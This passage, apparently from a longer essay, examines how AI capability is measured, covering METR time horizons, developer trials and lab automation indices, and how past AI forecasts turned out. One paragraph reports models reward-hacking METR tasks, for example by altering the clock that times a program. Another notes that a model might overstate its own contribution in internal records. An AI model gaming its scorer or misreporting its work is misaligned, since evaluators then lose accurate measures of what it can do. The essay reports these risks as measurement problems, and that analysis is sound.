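Suppose the slope is 1 for both an easy and a hard test. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 50 per cent. Model B scores 90 per cent on the easy test and 50 per cent on the hard one. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 90 per cent. A score of 90 per cent means a model is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units, above the test's difficulty. B is therefore 2.2 units above A, and C is 2.2 units above B. The method puts C 4.4 units above A, although they have no test in common, and predicts that C would score about 99 per cent on the easy test.

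According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch sets the scale of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and uses benchmarks for coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a series of actions. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so the scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index can show that progress has sped up, but a forecast of 170 points cannot be used to work out which jobs a model with that score could do.

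### What a common factor shows

A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In "Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models", Ilić and Gignac found this pattern in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. One general factor explained much of the variation, as psychologists have found in people. In "Revealing the structure of language model capabilities" (2023), Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and thought three factors described the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. These findings are compatible, because distinct abilities can improve together.

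The common factor is good evidence that progress has been broad across the tests. Deep Blue had no comparable spread of abilities. But a common factor doesn't show that models have one underlying ability. Among children aged 4 to 16, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Similarly, models with more training do better on most tests, whether or not the same ability produces the scores. Comparing models trained with equal compute and data would be a better check.

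The factor also covers only the kinds of task in the sample. A model could have the highest index score and still be unable to do a physical task such as folding a shirt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-zero score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that high scores may not carry over even to a new kind of puzzle. A common factor does not establish predictive validity either. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that structural and predictive tests give different results for benchmarks of economically valuable work, so passing one kind of test does not show that a benchmark would pass the other.

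### How METR measures task length

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, chose a unit that people already understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR works it out as follows:

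1. It collects tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can score automatically. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than a day.
2. It pays skilled people to attempt them, typically about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.
3. It has each model attempt each task several times.
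4. For each model, it fits a logistic curve to the results: ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*.
5. It finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. There p/(1 − p) is 1, and its logarithm is 0, so α = β log₂ t and the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points imply that β is about 0.41, so each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a third. The model would complete about 40 per cent of tasks twice as long as its 50 per cent horizon, and 22 per cent of tasks that take a person 40 hours.

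In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considered a simpler explanation, that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the model's 50 per cent horizon. Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon would be about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure. The real curve is flatter, so Opus 4.5 must fail some short tasks and complete some very long ones.

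In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 per cent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60 per cent of cases. A five-hour horizon is therefore closer to meaning that a model can reliably do half of the five-hour tasks than that it has an even chance of doing each one.

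*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) stresses that the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended. A model might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes, and METR would still count the task as five hours long.

### Two forecasts from 320 minutes

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. METR also gave two doubling times for the best models: 88.6 days since 2024 and 196.5 days since 2019. We can extrapolate both with the formula for Moore's law, multiplying the starting value by 2^(t/d):

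| Doubling time | Calculation | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 320 × 2^(365/88.6) = 5,560 minutes | 93 hours | About 1,600 hours |
| 196.5 days | 320 × 2^(365/196.5) = 1,160 minutes | 19 hours | About 70 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of almost five after one year and 23 after two. By then, the forecast task length is nearly a working year under the faster trend and less than two weeks under the slower one. Both trends fit METR's measurements, so the choice between them depends on whether the faster progress since 2024 will continue.

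The slower trend soon seemed to underestimate progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher noted that this trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She found her own software engineering forecasts much too conservative a month after making them. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had reached "at least" 16 hours. METR added that this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, so its measurements could not show whether the faster trend was right.

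### Long tasks and scoring

Measurements at the upper end of the scale are weak because long tasks are expensive to time. METR's larger set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. METR used estimates for the other 26. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder*, which extends METR's trend to tasks of a working month and a working year, follows METR in leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours.

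Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although the models had not changed. The estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is within the old margin of error but enough to change a long extrapolation considerably.

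Nguyen and Fithian also found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look like tenfold improvements on METR's chart. They warn that for tasks longer than those METR now has, difficulty could again rise unusually slowly or quickly with length.

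Models can also cheat. METR changed or removed some tasks because they were easy to "reward-hack", which means satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the work. For example, a model that has to make a program faster might alter the clock that times it. A small amount of cheating can greatly inflate the measured horizon. If a fifth of Opus 4.5's apparent successes on five-hour tasks were cheats, its true success rate on them would be 40 per cent rather than 50. If it cheated at a similar rate on tasks of other lengths, the slope calculated above implies that its true horizon would be only about half as long. But counting every cheat as a failure can understate a model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly.

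Even a perfectly accurate time horizon for software tasks would not necessarily apply to other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that how long people take on a video-understanding task barely predicts whether models get it right, and a 2026 study that found a similarly weak link across a broad range of jobs. Kwa and colleagues forecast that, if their results carried over to real software work, models would automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

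### Developers outside the tests

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of how AI affected developers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

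The best models of the time had horizons of about an hour, and a typical task in the trial took about two hours. The programmers had to understand and correct the model's output, and the code had to meet the standards of a large existing project, including those for style and documentation. An automatic scorer checks only whether the code works. The trial covered a few experts working on familiar code, for whom AI had the least to add, so it doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general.

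METR began a larger trial later that year with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now appeared to be about 18 per cent faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent faster, though both results were consistent with no speedup. METR considered the figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the trial or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

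Counting the code AI writes is easier than running a trial, but writing code is only part of producing software. If a team spends 40 of every 100 hours on a release writing code, and AI makes the writing five times faster, the release takes 68 hours and the team can produce about one and a half times as many releases. If programmers use the saved time to write more code, they mainly lengthen the queue for review. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The share of code that AI writes therefore resembles Cyc's count of assertions, which also grew much faster than the system's usefulness.

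### An automated research intern

Some laboratories now set targets for AI that does AI research and judge for themselves whether they have met them. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target.

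OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is closer to DARPA's milestones for vision, which used terms such as "crude objects" and "simple terrain", than to ARPA's pass mark for speech. It includes no required success rate, list of tasks or limit on how much help the system may have.

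The announcement reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though OpenAI noted that they also had much more computing power. These figures measure use, so an agent that fails after eight hours adds as much to the total agent time as one that succeeds. eWeek rightly comments that we can't infer from the 3.1 figure how many researchers the agents could replace.

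The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had done what researchers asked, and found that they succeeded more often in July than in January across several levels of difficulty. It excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are shorter than the "few days" in the definition. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. An intern needs supervision too, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, but the definition is so loose that it is hard to imagine what evidence could.

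### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research and engineering work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was at AL5.

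This measurement is more informative than a single announcement because Anthropic can repeat it and the figure can go down. But measuring the share above a threshold can exaggerate a change. If a school's pass mark is 50 and most pupils score 48, raising their scores by three marks will make most of them pass. Similarly, if much of Anthropic's work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could account for most of the rise.

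The ratings also depend on judgement. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If a model overstates its own contribution in the records, the score could rise. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor important measures.

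### METR's inspection of Anthropic

METR published an outside check of Anthropic's progress on 5 November 2026. It had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 of its staff. It measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main finding that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

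METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which limits what anyone can forecast from compute alone. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80 per cent, with great uncertainty.

The staff's own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and had already warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that such surveys are hard to calibrate. Self-reports can be wrong, as they were for the developers who misjudged their own speed in 2025. But individual staff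 can also gain a lot while the company gains much less. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only about twice as fast.

The finding has the same limits as the index it is based on. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions the acceleration may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, not for messier work. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis of an earlier Claude model, adds that a company may optimise for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own version of the index rise faster than Epoch's.

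METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though the companies provide access and computing credits. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important conclusions.

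## How forecasts built on metrics and milestones turned out

Researchers have been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and enough of the dates they predicted have passed to check their accuracy. Checking is difficult because many early forecasters gave neither a probability nor a clear test of success.

### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, we need a date, a probability and a resolution rule, which states in advance what will count as the event happening. We also need a baseline, a simple method that the forecaster ought to beat. Few long-range forecasts come with all four. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy studied forecasts made at least ten years ahead and learned little of value, for reasons he gave in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019). The forecasts were often too vague to judge, rarely stated how confident the forecaster was, and usually lacked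 a baseline for comparison. Simon and Newell's chess prediction, for instance, had a date and a clear test but no probability. Lenat gave odds that Cyc would dramatically change how the world works, but that outcome has no clear test.

The usual measure for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score. For *n* yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 means complete confidence in the right answer every time.

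For example, OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas, and the AI Digest website asked people how likely some of these ratings were to rise during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median answers as 60 per cent for cyberattacks, 65 per cent for acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so these answers score

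(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26.

Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, and the weapons question alone accounts for most of the penalty. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

A score of 0.25 is not always the right baseline. If only one event in ten happens, a forecaster who always says 10 per cent scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events.

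### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range and the 50 per cent year if it gave one. Vaguer wording required judgement, because "within thirty years" could mean a deadline thirty years away or a range whose midpoint is fifteen years away.

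Predictions of when AI would arrive often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34 per cent) put its arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). They suspected that people favour this range because it lets them claim their work will matter soon, with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. They found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

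Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these clustered in the same way. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might share the same biases, but the resemblance is weak evidence because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed. A 1965 prediction that AI was 80 years away could not be in that group.

The most quoted conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then compared four groups of people, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions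 Dataset* gives median dates for the same groups, from a cleaned version of the collection with 65 predictions:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
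| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups are small, but people who had chosen to work on general intelligence expected it 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the field because they were optimists, and the data fit either explanation.

Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but stood by the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. He pointed out that experts still disagreed widely, that many past predictions had failed, and that people rarely get good at a task without feedback. The last point seems especially strong, since someone who predicts AI in 20 years has to wait 20 years to learn from the result.

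Another problem is that people choose whether to publish a prediction. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. People with a surprising date are probably more eager to announce it.

### Were the early researchers overconfident?

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found it partly true that, as the usual story has it, AI's founders embarrassed the field by promising human-level machines within a few years.

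Some founders were too optimistic. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1970 he moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Unusually, he gave ranges, but even 2004, the latest year his 1970 forecast allowed, passed without such a machine. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

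The most extreme quotation is less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. Another researcher interviewed for the article complained of invented quotations, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

Muehlhauser also defends Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. This reading is generous, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. Simon's remark about comparative advantage therefore doesn't weaken his claim about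 what machines would be able to do.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were more pessimistic than the handful of people who had published early predictions, and not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. The 1972 survey asked 67 computer scientists in or near AI when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. The first group was wrong by 1992, few people would say that the second was right by 2022, and the third could still be right.

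The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems that companies could sell. The collection Armstrong and Sotala used contains only three predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. Two are Moravec's, and all three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain. Since few people were forecasting general intelligence, the commercial disappointments of the 1980s don't count as failed forecasts of it.

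Muehlhauser also warns that the collection covers a narrow set of people. About 70 per cent of the cleaned version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

### What researchers expected in 2016

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose whom to ask. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about human-level AI and about 32 narrower milestones. For each milestone, respondents estimated how many years away a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of feasibility was, where "feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. Levermore (2023) checked the answers in February 2023.

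| Milestone | Median years until an even chance | Achieved, in Levermore's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
| Beat people at Angry Birds | 4 | No |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 5 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 5.5 | No |
| Write good Python code | 10 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 10 | Yes |
| Make a video from a photograph | 10 | Yes |
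| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | No |
| Find and prove top theorems | 50 | No |

By Levermore's estimate, the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones to happen by then, and ten had. Programs that wrote text and code had progressed faster than expected, and those that played games or controlled robots more slowly. Eight milestones had passed their median date, by which the researchers gave them an even chance of happening, and four of the eight had happened, as the forecasts implied.

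The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 or 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything one and a half times sooner. Levermore concluded that they had done fairly well. They were about right on the overall pace but knew less about which milestones would come first. Giving all 32 milestones the same probability of 28 per cent, in line with the nine the researchers expected, would have scored about 0.22. Levermore rounded their probabilities down, which counts against them, and had to make some subjective judgements about which milestones had happened.

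The forecasts about mathematics may turn out to be decades too late. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, after AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided she had been wrong, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

The answers also depended on how the survey worded the question. When Grace's team asked for the year in which human-level AI would have a 50 per cent chance, the median was 40 years away. When they asked for the probability of human-level AI within 40 years, the median was 30 per cent, although consistent answers would have given 50. For writing a top-forty song, the first wording gave a 50 per cent chance within ten years and the second gave 27.5 per cent. But when Levermore checked ten milestones,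 the second wording gave later dates for only five. It gave earlier dates for two and made no difference for three.

The definition of the milestone matters even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives the results of the 2023 survey, which Grace's team published in 2025. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines. Businesses might take decades to adopt them, but 69 years is a very long time to go without using machines that do every job better than people. Many respondents probably did not compare their two answers.

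Respondents' median forecast for human-level AI was 2056 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. Over the next year, in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier. Respondents were right to revise their forecasts if they had learned something, but a date that could move so far on one year's news was not a firm basis for planning.

### A contest on benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are much easier to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best program at the time scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent by 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the result in June 2022 was 50.3 per cent.

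They also predicted 57 per cent on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, and the result was about 68. Both results were in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasters had been overconfident and their predictions too low. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which measures whether image-recognition programs can resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

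The contest's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made the MMLU forecast look worse than it was. But Steinhardt had separately paid a group with a strong record, who had no such limit, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3 per cent even by then. Steinhardt had thought the original forecasts too optimistic.

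The MATH result also depended on luck. Google published its 50.3 per cent on the day the contest's first year closed. Had the year closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7 per cent and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. When one new model can raise a score by more than 40 points, the accuracy of a forecast for a particular day is weak evidence of whether the forecaster understood the trend.

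The forecasters did better a year later. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score of 69.6 per cent was close to the middle of Steinhardt's own distribution, and that the public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did. He ranked AI experts next, followed by two groups of superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on other subjects. His ranking is partly provisional because two of the groups had forecast only 2024 and later, so he had to judge them against newer forecasts.

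Those two groups came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. That doesn't contradict Steinhardt, who looked only at two AI benchmarks. The questions about long-term risk, which mattered most to the institute, are still open.

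### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey, which supplied the example of a Brier score, had 421 respondents, most of them early in their careers in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were therefore among the most optimistic forecasters anywhere about the speed of AI, and might have been expected to overshoot. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

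| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
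| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. A forecast of no change would have been far off on every benchmark except SWE-bench Verified, where its error would have been only slightly larger than the median forecast's.

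Respondents overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of more than three, though Epoch AI suspects many simply picked a small round number. It found the error in revenue more striking, because the median forecast was only about half the actual figure. Part of that error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' total was already about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the correct figure would have given about $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

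### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Their follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and concludes that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, changes that take a year in the scenario would take about 18 months.

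The average includes errors in both directions. One of the graders pointed out in a discussion at Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario. The scenario's estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025 was too high. AI Futures Project explains that the scenario came out before METR's trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. That result changed the graders' view of the starting point, so this part of the shortfall doesn't mean that progress during 2025 was slow.

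The AI 2027 team graded its own work, but it deserves credit for publishing numbers that others can check. It is less clear what the scenario's title commits the team to. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted the most plausible story that still had a lot of detail, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Each added detail makes the story less likely to be right in full. If humans still do most AI research at the end of 2027, that will count against the scenario, but much less against someone who gave that outcome an even chance.

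### Too high, then too low?

Good, Minsky and Cyc's developers all gave dates that passed without the result, while the more recent MATH, Cybench and revenue forecasts were all too low. The early failures were mostly about complete abilities ten or more years ahead, and the recent ones were mostly about test scores a year or so ahead, so the contrast is weak evidence that early forecasters expected too much and recent ones expect too little.

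The contrast between the periods shrinks if we compare similar forecasts. In the 1980s DARPA's planners were right about a 10,000-word speech recogniser, and Moravec was roughly right about the speed of computers. Both had forecast something they could count. In the 2020s people have still expected too much of AI in practical work. Developers in METR's study thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and robots did not fold laundry by the date forecast. The type of target explains much of the difference that people attribute to the period. Revenue is the main exception, since it measures something customers pay for and still grew faster than even optimists expected.

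Different resolution rules also push forecast errors in opposite directions. Steinhardt's contest used the highest score credibly claimed for any system, so an unexpected advance by one team was enough to raise the result. DARPA's driverless scout vehicle needed vision, planning and hardware to work together, so an unexpected problem in any one of them would delay it.

People also remember forecasts selectively. Far more people know the quotation that Minsky denied than know that most respondents to the 1972 survey were cautious. Successful forecasts can become famous too. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay describing AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* celebrates how much he got right, while noting that he dated American chip export controls more than a year too late and expected AI propaganda that did not appear. The essay deserves its reputation, but thousands of people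 made predictions in 2021, and we hear about his because it did well.

Many recent forecasts were too high. *2025 in AI predictions* checks some of the boldest claims about that year and gives a rating of mostly false to Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. No OpenAI model did. A collection of only such claims would make people in the 2020s look as overconfident as those in the 1960s.

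A fair test of forecasts fixes the questions first and then counts every answer. Open Philanthropy did this in 2019, when it commissioned forecasts on 111 questions from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 had resolved by June 2023. Even collections like this contain less evidence than the number of questions suggests. Better language models raised scores on both MATH and MMLU, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would get both wrong for the same reason.

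Forecasters may also have become too cautious after the early failures. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and in 1984 senior researchers warned of an "AI winter" if expectations rose too high. That caution was sensible for decades. It could help explain why researchers underestimated progress once it sped up, but nobody has tested this.

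### Why people who see the same numbers disagree

Part of the disagreement about dates comes from differing definitions, as the gap between 2047 and 2116 suggests. But Sarma and colleagues report that much of it remains when people agree on the definition and the facts. Even people with similar training in the same organisation can reach very different conclusions from the same data.

One reason is that forecasters disagree about what the data predict. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median date was about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that general intelligence is decades away. The two can expect similar benchmark scores next year, because their main dispute is over how well those scores indicate progress towards replacing human workers. More accurate extrapolation cannot settle this disagreement about predictive validity.

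Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do nearly any job. For example, two forecasters might both expect AI to reach expert scores on every current benchmark in two years. The first thinks that such a system could do nearly any job, so her date is two years away. The second thinks that it would still lack something important, perhaps the ability to keep learning on the job, which will take a new idea. He has no trend to extrapolate for new ideas and can't estimate the chance from benchmark scores, so he guesses that the chance of finding this one is 2 per cent a year. At that rate, it would take about 34 years to reach an even chance of having found it. At 10 per cent a year, it would take under seven.

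Armstrong and Sotala described this as the difference between grind and insight. People can predict fairly well how long it takes to do more of what they already know how to do, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Moravec and Cyc's developers both treated general intelligence as mostly grind, to be reached by accumulating computing power in his case and hand-entered knowledge in theirs. People who extrapolate from today's models make a similar assumption, but they have much better evidence that more computation brings broader ability.

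In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but neither group was significantly more accurate on these short-term questions. We would expect this result if the groups differed mainly about what the scores mean.

To separate them, we need observations for which they predict different results. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Someone who thinks today's methods cannot handle long, messy work would find the first hard to explain. The second is harder to judge, because laboratories measure their own automation and have not agreed on what counts as automated.

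Economic results could also help. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue in 2025 grew faster than either group expected, which counts against his claim about usefulness. But companies may be paying for help with work that people still direct and check, and a sceptic can expect a great deal of such spending. The sceptic's view would be much harder to defend if companies began handing whole jobs to AI systems, including tasks nobody had prepared the systems for, and found that the systems no longer needed human supervision.
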